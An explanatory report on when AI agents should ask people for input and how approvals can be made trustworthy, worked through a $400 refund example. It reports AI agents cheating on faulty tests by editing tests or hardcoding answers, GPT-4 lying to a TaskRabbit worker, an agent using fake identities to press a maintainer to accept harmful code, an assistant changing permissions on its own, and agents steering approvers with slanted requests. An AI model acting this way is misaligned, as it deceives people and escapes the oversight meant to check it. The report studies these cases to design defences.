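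Asking useful questions is also a different skill from using the answers. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave six models 341 short requests for software, such as games and websites. The models were told to question a simulated user and then write a full specification. The average specification had 193 requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most productive questions, 33% of which revealed at least one requirement, but its specifications were the second worst. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best specifications, although only 20% of its questions revealed a requirement, the lowest share of any model. Chen and colleagues think some models are better at combining what they learn over several turns. Good guessing would have the same effect, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have had an advantage because the simulated user was also GPT-5.6 Sol.

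The share of productive questions depended heavily on how the user answered. It averaged 45% with a simulated expert who gave precise answers, 21% with a user who kept changing their mind and 18% with a vague user. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stopped after two or three rounds with the expert but continued for 14 or 15 with the vague user, although only 8% of its questions to that user revealed anything. Under Horvitz's rule it should have stopped much earlier, because each question takes time and the first few had shown that this user would add little.

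### Detecting a gap and acting on it

An agent that doesn't ask may have failed to detect that it needed input, or it may have detected this and gone ahead anyway. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tried to separate these two failures for ordinary tools. They gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. They first had each model answer every question ten times without the tool, and classed the tool as necessary for that model if any of the ten answers was wrong.

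The models often called tools unnecessarily or failed to call them when needed. These mismatches occurred on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily on 38% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to use it on 39% when it should have.

The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model needed the tool. In the two models they traced case by case, the probe's prediction was correct in most mismatches, but the model did the opposite. This happened even when the probe's confidence was very high. When they used the probe to force or block tool calls on new problems, Qwen3-8B's mismatches fell from 42% to 9% on arithmetic and from 30% to 20% on factual questions.

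Cheng, Fan and colleagues conclude that models often register a need but don't act on it. Their evidence is a little weaker than this conclusion, because a probe can detect anything that correlates with difficulty, such as the length of a sum. The probe worked less well on factual questions, whose wording gives little sign of how hard they are.

The result only partly applies to asking people. A calculator costs almost nothing and doesn't make mistakes, so *c* and *e* are close to zero, and under the rule a model should use it whenever *p* is below 1. This is roughly the researchers' definition of necessity. A model that is right nine times out of ten should ask a person about a $400 refund but not a $90 one, so a probe would have to be combined with the costs. The kind of need also differs. A model's activations may reflect how well it multiplies, but they can't reveal that a customer has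 a third account if nothing in the conversation suggests it. Developers who use a commercial model through its public interface usually can't read its activations.

Trinh and colleagues provide more direct evidence about asking, though from few cases. They had a language model classify the agents' failures. In 8 of 20 database failures where Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong, even though it could have called `ask_human`. The GPT models mostly failed earlier, by adopting a wrong belief without noticing that they were missing information. A runtime that blocked final answers while the agent's own notes recorded an open question might reduce the first kind of failure. It wouldn't help with the second, because an agent that doesn't notice missing information wouldn't record a question about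 it.

### Setting a calibrated threshold

Developers can improve the decision by measuring how reliable the model's guesses are and using the result to set a threshold for asking. A well-known early example is KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots. A language model scored possible next steps, and the robot asked a person when more than one remained plausible. KnowNo relied on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that a support company could apply as follows.

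1. The company collects 500 past refunds for which it knows the right account.
2. For each refund, the model gives every account of the customer a score, and the company records the score of the right one.
3. The company sets the threshold so that 95% of the right accounts score at or above it.
4. For a new refund, the agent keeps the accounts that reach the threshold. It pays if exactly one remains and asks otherwise.

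If new refunds resemble the old ones, the accounts kept will include the right one about 95% of the time. The method's main advantage is that the scores don't have to be true probabilities. But the failures, about 5% of all refunds, may be concentrated among those the agent pays without asking. If it pays half of all refunds this way, up to 10% of those payments could be wrong, so the company should check their error rate separately. The method also doesn't help if the search never found the right account.

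An agent can use a threshold to decide whether to ask, but it needs another way to choose the question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes choosing questions by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. This would rule out questions whose answers the agent can already predict. The expected reduction needs to be combined with the loss, because a question can remove a lot of uncertainty about something unimportant, such as whether the customer ordered by phone or online.

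### Training with a price on questions

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions by rewarding useful ones and penalizing the rest. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and at the end added the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, the model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and passed more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about asking.

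The sizes of the rewards and penalties determine how readily the model asks. If a question has a chance *q* of hitting a new gap in a task with four gaps, its expected reward is (0.3 + 0.25)*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*), which is positive whenever *q* exceeds about 15%. A model that followed these incentives exactly could ask five or six useless questions for each useful one. That may be acceptable when a Llama model answers, but a company whose questions go to a busy specialist should set a larger penalty for useless ones.

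Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train a model with separate rewards for when to ask and how to ask. The first depends on whether the request was ambiguous. The second measures how much the user's reply raised the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer, so a vague question that gets a useless reply earns little reward. Their 7-billion-parameter model did better than the strongest competing method, which used a larger model. They tested it on question answering, not on agents that can move money.

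Training may not be able to eliminate the need for questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that an agent must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. The proof presumably depends on assumptions about the environment, but the intuition is reasonable, because agents keep meeting new situations that their past experience hasn't prepared them for.

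### Telling the model to ask

The simplest way to get an agent to ask is to instruct it to. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared three instructions. They told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, that it should check carefully that it had everything it needed, or that asking was critical to success. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of shortened reports on which the agent failed to ask, and the second is the share of full reports on which it asked needlessly.

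| Model | May ask | Check carefully | Asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The strongest wording reduced both errors in Claude Sonnet 4, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything, made DeepSeek ask less and had no effect on Qwen. These models are old, and the researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so the exact figures matter less than the variation between models. A developer who switches models should test the instruction again with both complete and incomplete requests, since a test with only incomplete ones would have missed Llama's unnecessary questions. Li and colleagues had similar trouble with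 instructions alone, as their models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help.

### Simulated users and real ones

Almost all these results come from simulated users, who reply immediately, never get tired and usually have the full task description. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may be more cooperative than real people.

Tang, Fan and colleagues collected 79 sessions with 19 real participants to measure part of the difference between real and simulated users. In 43% of cases where an agent proposed a wrong plan, people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. The figure was 7% for a simulated user that the researchers hadn't adjusted to match real behaviour.

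We can estimate the effect on the refund by assuming that the agent keeps its original guess when a reply leaves out the needed fact, and that all other replies are correct. Asking then saves an average of $37.20 if 7% of replies leave out the fact, as with the simulated user, and $22.80 if 43% do, as with the real participants. After the $15 cost is subtracted, the benefit falls from about $22 to $8. The true drop may be smaller, because answering a direct question about an account is easier than correcting a flawed schedule.

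Simulated users can also be less reliable than people. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Agents that got a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, while other agents that had asked scored 0.29. Some benchmarks may therefore underestimate how much asking helps.

A trial in a working support department would give a better answer. The company could compare four policies for the account question: never ask, let the model decide, use a calibrated threshold, and always ask. The questions would go to customers and employees who, unlike the participants in the Human Tool study, have other things to do. The trial should run for several weeks so that any fatigue has time to appear.

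The agent would have to record its best guess before each question, and someone would later check every refund against the payment records. The company could then count the needless questions, where the guess was already right, and the missed questions, where the agent paid the wrong account without asking. It should also measure how many minutes people spent answering and how long customers waited. With those figures, it could replace the assumed values of *p*, *c* and *e* with its own.

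The trial would need about 430 refunds per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong payments from 10% to 5%, and about 2,300 to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. The company should also assign each employee to a single policy. If the same people answered questions under all four, the agent that always asks would tire them, and their answers to the other agents would get worse too. Assigning policies by employee rather than by refund means the trial needs more refunds, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

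## Whether the question and the answer can be trusted

An agent that asks at the right moment can still pay the wrong person if the question or the answer isn't genuine. For the $400 refund, the companies involved have to check who is asking, whether the request describes the payment that will go out, who answered, and what the answer permits. All four checks have to pass. For example, a supervisor could sign in properly and approve an accurate description of the payment, but the software could then apply her approval to the next ten refunds too.

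### Who is asking

A customer who sees a form about her refund needs to know whether it came from the payment provider. The Model Context Protocol requires the client to make clear which server is requesting information. But each server reports its own name, and two servers may report the same one. The support software should therefore show a name that the company's administrator chose when connecting the server.

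Web pages need more care because they can ask for passwords. The client should highlight the domain, which identifies whose site it is, as well as showing the full address and waiting for consent before it loads anything. An address that begins with `pay.example.com` may belong to someone else if the domain continues after that. The client should also warn about suspicious addresses, such as those with lookalike letters from other alphabets.

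Servers must not put personal information in a link's address. They also must not send a link that signs in whoever opens it, because anyone who obtained the link could act as the user. They should not put clickable links in forms, because the user would not see the warnings that come with a web-page request.

Since July 2026, servers may ask users questions only while handling a request from the client, a rule that was previously a recommendation. Descope, which sells identity software, argues that every question now traces back to something the user started. This is less reassuring with agents, because the agent may have made the call without the user noticing. The client can help by showing the pending call beside the question.

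### Checking who opened the link

A genuine link can still reach the wrong person. The specification illustrates this with two users of an honest server, Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice starts a refund, and the provider sends her a link for connecting a bank account. She tricks Bob into opening it. Bob signs in to his bank, believing he is connecting his account to his own profile. If the provider assumes that Alice completed the page, it gives her profile access to Bob's bank account. Displaying the link's domain wouldn't have warned Bob, because the domain was genuine.

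The server must therefore verify that the person who started the request is the one who completes it.

1. The server stores the request under the identity of the user who is signed in through the client.
2. It sends a link to a page on its own site instead of the bank's sign-in page.
3. When someone opens the page, the server uses the browser's session cookie, a small piece of data stored at sign-in, to find out who that person is.
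4. If the two identities match, the server sends the person on to the bank. If they don't, it stops.

Both identities must come from sign-ins that the server can verify. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server should not rely on a typed statement such as "I am joe@example.com".

If the support software uses one company login for all its customers, the provider would store every request under the company's identity, and this check would reject every honest customer who opened a link. Dropping the check would put Bob at risk again. Instead, each customer could sign in to the provider before the refund starts, or the provider could check that the person who opened the link is the customer recorded on the order.

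Case numbers need similar protection. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from accepting an identifier as proof of who the user is. Someone who guesses that C-8842 follows C-8841 shouldn't get access to the next customer's refund. The server can prevent this by storing each case under its user's verified identity and rejecting the number from anyone else.

### Whether the request describes the real action

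Researchers have shown that approval requests can misdescribe the action they ask about. The main defence is for the runtime, not the model, to write the request, using the exact arguments it will execute. For the refund, the supervisor might see this:

```text
Tool:     issue_refund
Case:     C-8841
Order:    O-5512
Account:  A-2277
Amount:   $400.00

Agent's explanation (not verified):
Refund for returned goods.
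```

*Approve What, Exactly?* tested such a display on 15 language models acting as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they read only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a display built from the call itself. Their refusals of harmless requests also rose from none to 16%, mostly because the test used placeholder text instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2%. No people took part in this test, but the experiment by Hossain and colleagues found that human reviewers approved fewer harmful requests when they saw more of the facts.

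The display has to be complete. In a simulation in the same study, 20% of attacks succeeded when the approver saw only the payee and the amount, and 6% when the approver saw everything. The approver also has to read the display. For a simulated approver who always believed the agent's explanation, the full display helped only after the researchers removed the explanation. The language models weren't misled in this way, and the study can't show how people would behave. A cautious developer could hide the explanation until the approver has read the arguments.

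The host can build this display only for actions it controls. When the payment provider asks its own question, the client shows a message that the provider wrote, and the payment happens on the provider's server. The client has no independent way to check that the message matches the payment. It is reasonable to trust a company that already handles the customer's money, but less reasonable to trust a newly installed server.

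### Who answered

When the customer submits a form, the client's software sends the server `"action": "accept"`, but a script could send the same message with nobody present. The server's signature on `requestState` doesn't show that a person answered, only that the server wrote the state.

Approval gates have the same weakness. *Approve What, Exactly?* examined ten agent runtimes and found that none produces an approval record an outsider could verify, although this finding rests on the researchers' reading of the software's interfaces. An auditor who finds "approved" in a saved run therefore has to trust the company that stored the record.

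Better evidence requires something that the agent can't produce. Companies usually choose among three methods:

| Method | What the supervisor does | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-in session | Clicks "Approve" while logged in | The answer came through her account | Software that can use her session can click too |
| Passkey | Unlocks a key on her phone or laptop with a fingerprint, face or PIN | Someone who could unlock her device approved | Some passkeys sync to other devices, so security also depends on the account that syncs them |
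| Hardware key | Touches a separate physical device | Someone holding that device approved | She has to carry it, and the company has to replace lost ones |

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The service holds the public key, and the supervisor's device signs with the private one. To get her approval for the refund, the service sends the device a challenge that includes a digest of the exact payment, and the device signs it after she unlocks the key. If anyone later changes the amount, the digest changes and the signature no longer matches. But the device signs the challenge without displaying it, so she still depends on the approval page to show the correct payment.

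*A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update article by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, suggests that a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests. For riskier ones it recommends a passkey or a biometric check, because the record of an approval is worthless if the agent can click the approval button itself. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposed login system for agents, recommends passkeys that can't leave the approver's device. It also lets people approve from a different device than the one the agent runs on.

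TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* argues for hardware keys. Its author manages products at Yubico, which sells such keys. Keeping a key on one device makes it harder to steal, but the article includes no test showing that hardware keys prevent more wrongful approvals than ordinary passkeys.

There is also little independent evidence that a separate device helps. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, approving on a phone gave the same results as approving on a trusted display on the agent's own machine in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. But the researchers never tampered with that machine's display, so the test couldn't detect the main benefit of a second device. A company might reasonably accept approval through the supervisor's browser session for a $400 refund if the agent can't reach that browser,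 but require a passkey on her phone for a $40,000 refund.

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a standard format for signed approvals. The proposal is still a draft, and Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company behind the format. Schrock acknowledges that a signature doesn't show that the approver understood the action or that the action was safe. A signature also identifies a key rather than a person, so an auditor has to trust the list that connects keys to employees. Schrock wants the employer to control that list, because an outside approval service that controlled it could register its own key under a supervisor's name.

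Even a perfect signature doesn't show that the person paid attention to what they approved. The testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment might well have approved many of them even if they had needed to touch a hardware key each time.

### What the answer permits

An approval is safest when it covers one action with one set of arguments, can be used only once and expires soon. European rules for remote payments require something similar, called dynamic linking. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment becomes invalid if either changes.

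*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Many agents hold a reusable access key, so someone who manipulates the agent once may be able to use the key many times. In the paper's design, a separate program called the custodian keeps the key. The agent proposes one exact operation, the user signs a grant for it, and the custodian carries it out and returns only the result. The researchers prove that the design meets six of their seven security requirements under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protecting the key in the custodian's memory, needs special hardware. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, so most of the added time comes from the user's approval.

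Withholding the key also helps when nobody is attacking. Vuppala describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permissions itself. If the refund agent can't pay without approval, an urgent message from a customer can't make it do so.

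The approved arguments must also stay fixed until the action runs. For this reason, the runtime in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) resumes from a saved copy of the complete call. OpenAI's kit rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ from those approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* found that only three of the eight approval mechanisms it could test fully protected the approved arguments from changes.

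In Schrock's example, an approval request expires 15 minutes after the software creates it. This suits a supervisor at her desk, but a specialist who takes two hours to reach the case would find the request expired. The software could keep the case in his queue for a day and wait until he opens it to create the request for him to sign. An approval could still be used twice within the 15 minutes, so it also needs a one-time number.

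Broader approvals save time but let a mistake do more harm. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, some products tie approval to the tool instead of the exact command. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated an option to "allow similar" actions within signed limits, and tested attempts to redirect an approved action to a new recipient. The option cut the success rate of these attempts from 20% to zero with a fairly attentive approver, but raised it from 30% to 70% with a careless one, because a single approval also covered later actions.

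### Why typed answers don't give permission

Many human-input tools return whatever someone types. Suppose the agent posts a question in a company chat and a person it can't identify replies, "The manager has approved this, refund $4,000." The agent may use the reply as information, perhaps by checking the records for the manager's approval, but the reply doesn't authorize the refund. The runtime should block the refund until someone with authority approves it on the approval screen.

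The same applies to honest answers, such as the customer's remark about her old email address. Even a real supervisor's "yes, go ahead" in a chat is a poor approval, because it doesn't specify the account or the amount. The runtime should also fill in the `answered_by` field from the person's sign-in, since anyone can type a name.

False text can still send a refund to the wrong account when the amount is too small to need approval, so the refund tool should check the account for every refund against the payment records.

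### The refund with all four checks

Suppose the supervisor has approved $400 for account A-1041. The provider then finds that the customer paid from an account that has since closed, and it asks her where to send the money.

1. The support software shows her the provider's form, with the administrator's name for the server and the refund she requested. The provider has tied the question to her sign-in.
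2. She chooses A-2277. The host compares her answer, as well as the call's arguments, with the supervisor's approval. The account has changed, so the host holds the repeated call.
3. The host shows the supervisor the order, the amount and the new account, taken from the call and the customer's answer.
4. She approves with her passkey, and the software stores this record with her signature:

```json
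{
  "action": "issue_refund",
  "case": "C-8841",
  "order": "O-5512",
  "account": "A-2277",
  "amount": 400,
  "approved_by": "supervisor-18",
  "approved_at": "2026-10-07T14:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T14:15:00Z",
  "use_once": "c71e04"
}
```

5. Before it releases the call, the host checks the signature, the supervisor's authority over refunds, the time and whether anyone has already used the approval. The provider checks that the account is still open and pays.

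If the customer writes at 14:05 that she is owed $500, the agent can propose the new amount, but the supervisor's approval doesn't cover it.

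## Whether being able to ask makes agents safer

The checks on the $400 refund protect the customer only if the agent goes through them. An agent that can't finish a task honestly may look for another way to finish it. Supporters of escalation, in which an agent hands a problem to a person, argue that agents look for workarounds less often when they have a legitimate way to report the problem. Critics reply that the agent also writes the report, so it can influence the person's answer.

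### Giving the agent a way to report a problem

Suppose the developer tells the refund agent to close every case, but a bug makes the payment tool reject the customer's account. The agent could pay into a different account or close the case without paying. If it has a reporting tool, it can also tell an employee that the payment tool is broken.

Francesca Gomez first tested this idea in 2025 in a simulated workplace where an agent could blackmail someone. The scenario came from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which describes such scenarios as artificial stress tests. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) reports that in that test, a channel for escalating the problem cut the rate of harmful actions across ten models from 38.73% to 1.21%.

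Her 2026 experiment tested eight newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on more ordinary work. The models were given nine programming problems with faulty automatic tests that could reject a correct solution. Some agents had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both. Each model attempted each problem five times under each condition. Gomez counted a run as cheating if the agent wrote expected answers into its code or changed the tests.

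| Share of runs with cheating | No reporting tool | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The tool reduced cheating by just over a third without the policy and by nearly half with it. The policy alone did more than the tool alone, so a developer who adds a channel but never states what is forbidden loses much of the benefit. A brief instruction in the prompt, with neither the tool nor the policy document, lowered cheating only to 16.9%.

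With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never cheated, and all the remaining cases came from the two Gemini models. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with the tool alone than with neither. Agents with both solved about as many problems (52.5%) as agents with neither (50.6%), which suggests that they weren't using reports as an excuse to give up.

Gomez screened 14 models and kept the eight that cheated in at least 8% of runs, so the averages describe models prone to cheating. The sample of nine problems is also small. More importantly for a company, the agents with the tool worked only on problems with faulty tests, so the experiment can't show how often they would file needless reports about tasks with nothing wrong.

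An earlier test found a larger effect on some models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. In one version, the models could end a run by flagging the task for human intervention. With this option, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Part of the drop may have come from ending the run early, because an agent that didn't flag the task could make up to ten submissions, and each failure gave it another reason to cheat.

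OpenAI reached a similar view after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Gomez, OpenAI's review lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four patterns that contributed to the break-in. Nobody has tested this judgement by rerunning the evaluation with a safe exit to see whether the agents would use it.

### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) ask when an agent's preference for acting alone is harmless to the person supervising it. In their model, a trained agent proposes an action at each step. The agent then chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee.

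| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person can keep, replace or stop the action |

In Overman and Bayati's setup, the person can't stop an agent that doesn't ask. They chose this rule to study what makes an agent defer voluntarily.

Their main theorem is that if the agent benefits from switching from asking to acting in some situation, the switch doesn't make the person worse off. The theorem rests on two assumptions.

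The first is that the interaction is a Markov potential game. This means that a single function, Φ, tracks the incentives of both sides: when either side changes its own behaviour, its expected value changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The person's value can then be written as:

person's value = Φ + *U*

Here *U* depends on the agent's behaviour but not on the person's. The second assumption, called ask-burden, is that *U* doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to acting, which means the person gets no separate benefit from being asked.

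In the proof, if the agent gains from the switch, Φ rises by the same amount. The person's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in *U*. Neither change is negative, so the person's value does not fall.

A designer can satisfy both assumptions by giving the agent and the person the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, questions and time spent overseeing. The theorem is then almost trivial, because anything that benefits one side benefits the other. If the rewards match only approximately, the protection weakens quickly. Suppose each side's reward can differ from the shared one by up to $1 per step, and each step counts for 99% as much as the one before. Under the bound that Overman and Bayati prove, a switch that benefits the agent could then cost the person up to $400.

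A tired supervisor shows how little the theorem promises even when the rewards match exactly. Suppose again that acting alone costs $40 on average, because the agent sometimes picks the wrong account, and that a question costs $15. If the supervisor checks a share *v* of the requests and always corrects the errors in those, asking costs:

$15 + (1 − *v*) × $40

The cost of her checking is the same in both cases, because she decides whether to oversee before she knows whether the agent will ask. When she checks every request, asking costs $15, so the agent asks. When she checks only a quarter of them, asking costs $45, so the agent does better by acting alone. The agent switches to acting alone once *v* drops below 37.5%. The theorem still holds, because acting alone costs her $40, which is less than the $45 for asking. But it compares acting alone with the reviews she does when tired, not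 with the careful reviews the company thinks it is paying for.

The agent and its supervisor can also get stuck in an arrangement where the agent never asks and the supervisor never checks. Neither gains by changing alone, even though both would be better off if the agent asked and the supervisor checked. Overman and Bayati prove that whenever a safe arrangement is possible, one exists that uses the least possible oversight. But learning in such games is generally guaranteed only to reach some stable arrangement, not necessarily that one.

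A misinformed supervisor causes a different problem, because the theorem protects her value only as the designer's reward measures it. If that reward is based on whether she was satisfied, a refund to the wrong account counts as a success as long as she doesn't know about the right one. Overman and Bayati also cite work on a related game in which private information leads even a well-intentioned agent to resist being shut down. An agent that knows more than its supervisor may expect her to decide wrongly, and so prefer not to ask.

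Their experiments don't test either kind of supervisor. In the more realistic experiment, they turned 144 scenarios about agents using tools into simplified decision problems and trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the "human". On 30 problems held back for testing, the agent asked 99.4% of the time at risky points and 3.9% at safe ones. This shows that the two models can learn to coordinate, but it can't show that asking prevents harm, because the researchers built the problems so that asking and overseeing together always led to a safe step.

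### When the agent writes the question

In the Oversight Game, asking is a bare signal with no content, but a real agent has to put its question into words. Suppose the refund agent has found two accounts, and neither appears in the payment record for the order. It could send the supervisor this:

"The customer has waited nine days and has returned the goods. Approve $400 to her business account, or delay the refund again?"

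Or it could send this:

"Neither of the customer's accounts appears in the payment record. Approve $400 to her business account anyway, or ask her which account she used?"

Every statement in the first request may be true, but the request steers the supervisor by not mentioning the missing record and by offering delay as the only alternative. Training on past approvals could lead an agent to write like this even if it has no plan to mislead anyone.

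Language models can change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, the AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

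The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

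This is only indirect evidence about approvals. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, whereas a refund agent has no such instruction. A supervisor can check a refund request against payment records, but no such record can settle a policy opinion. Participants also had little to lose by changing their minds or giving away a few pence. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, far longer than most people spend on an approval. A supervisor who has the records open may be much harder to persuade than the participants were, though one who spends only 15 seconds on the request may be easier.

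Approvals are also more worrying because an approval needs to last only until the payment goes out, so a short-lived effect is enough. The effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months.

If people are persuaded by how much an agent says, a company could limit the agent's explanation to a sentence or two. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this on approvals, but it is easy to try.

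### Agents that deceived or pressed people

The best-known early case is from 2023, when the testing group ARC Evals was examining OpenAI's GPT-4. The agent hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for small jobs, to help with captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The agent reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was one and told him it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle.

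According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the researchers' prompt told the agent to hire someone and gave it a false name, though people often retell the story as if the agent thought of hiring a human by itself. A researcher carried out its actions in the browser and, when the agent got stuck, replaced its reasoning with a hint to go back to the worker. The model did invent the lie about its eyesight. The plan still failed, because the puzzle had expired by the time the agent submitted the answer.

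In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the developers' safety filters for cyberattacks switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. A human maintainer had to accept the change, which was in effect an approval gate. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm outside the tests.

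AISI cautions that these were a few events under unusual conditions, and that it can't yet tell when the agent understood that the people were real. It also says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on someone's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The case gives some support to both sides of the argument. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, and a way to report an impossible task might have helped. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still broke the rules, and an agent like that would treat a person who can say no as another obstacle to get around.

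Mitchell (2026) reported in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that security specialists responded by warning about approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. An agent can get past a single reviewer just by trying repeatedly. If the reviewer wrongly approves a bad request 10% of the time and the agent can reword it and try again, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts is approved is about 41%. The software should therefore show the reviewer any earlier refusals for the same case. A second reviewer also helps, but less so if both read the same misleading text, because their mistakes are then not independent.

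### What companies owe the people their agents ask

Agents that consult people take up their time and sometimes affect their reputations. The participants in the persuasion experiments gave informed consent and earned about £12 an hour, although the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The TaskRabbit worker was paid too, and the agent added a 10% tip to his bill of $28.64. But he had asked directly what he was dealing with and received a false answer, so his agreement to help was not informed. The software maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test.

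A company can meet its basic duty to get consent by labelling every message from an agent as such and letting people decline without a penalty. For employees, answering should count as work, because a supervisor who handles 40 requests a day on top of her old job is using her own time to help the agent.

Reporting tools could add a lot to this workload. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tasks are faulty, and an agent reports all 10 along with 5% of the sound ones. Employees then receive about 60 reports, five out of six of them needless, while the agent's developer would see only that the agent had caught every fault.

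Blame is harder to assign fairly. If the supervisor approves the first version of the refund request and the money goes to the wrong place, the log records her name but not the fact that the request didn't mention the missing payment record. If the company disciplines her, it punishes her for a decision she couldn't assess, and whoever designed the request learns nothing. To judge such cases fairly, the company needs to keep a copy of the screen exactly as she saw it.

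The approval screen should also include a third button, "I can't tell from this". With only "approve" and "reject", a supervisor who lacks the facts must either take responsibility for a payment she can't judge or delay money the customer may be owed. If she presses the third button, the case should go to someone with access to the missing record, and the company should count how often this happens.

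### Separating the channel from the reviewer

If a company adds a reporting tool and a better approval screen in the same month and wrong refunds fall, it can't tell which change helped. An experiment could separate their effects by varying each independently. All agents would have the same approval requirement, and half would also have a tool for reporting problems. Half of the reviewers would see only the agent's description of the payment, and the other half would also see the payment records.

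The company would measure two things: how many wrong refunds the agents request, and what share of those the reviewers stop. A reporting tool should mainly affect the first, and better information the second. We can get a rough idea of the possible results by multiplying Gomez's cheating rates without a policy (23.6% and 15.0%) by the shares of harmful requests that reviewers approved in the study by Hossain and colleagues (55.0% with the shortest display and 24.2% with the fullest). For 1,000 cases in which the agent can't finish honestly, this gives:

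| Wrong refunds paid | Reviewer sees the agent's description | Reviewer sees the records |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting tool | 130 | 57 |
| Reporting tool | 83 | 36 |

On these figures, informing the reviewer prevents more wrong refunds than adding the tool, and doing both works best. But the multiplication assumes that the two effects don't interact. They might, because the agents that still request wrong refunds when they could report a problem may be the ones that write the most convincing requests. If so, reviewers would stop fewer of those requests, and the experiment would show a lower catch rate for agents with the tool.

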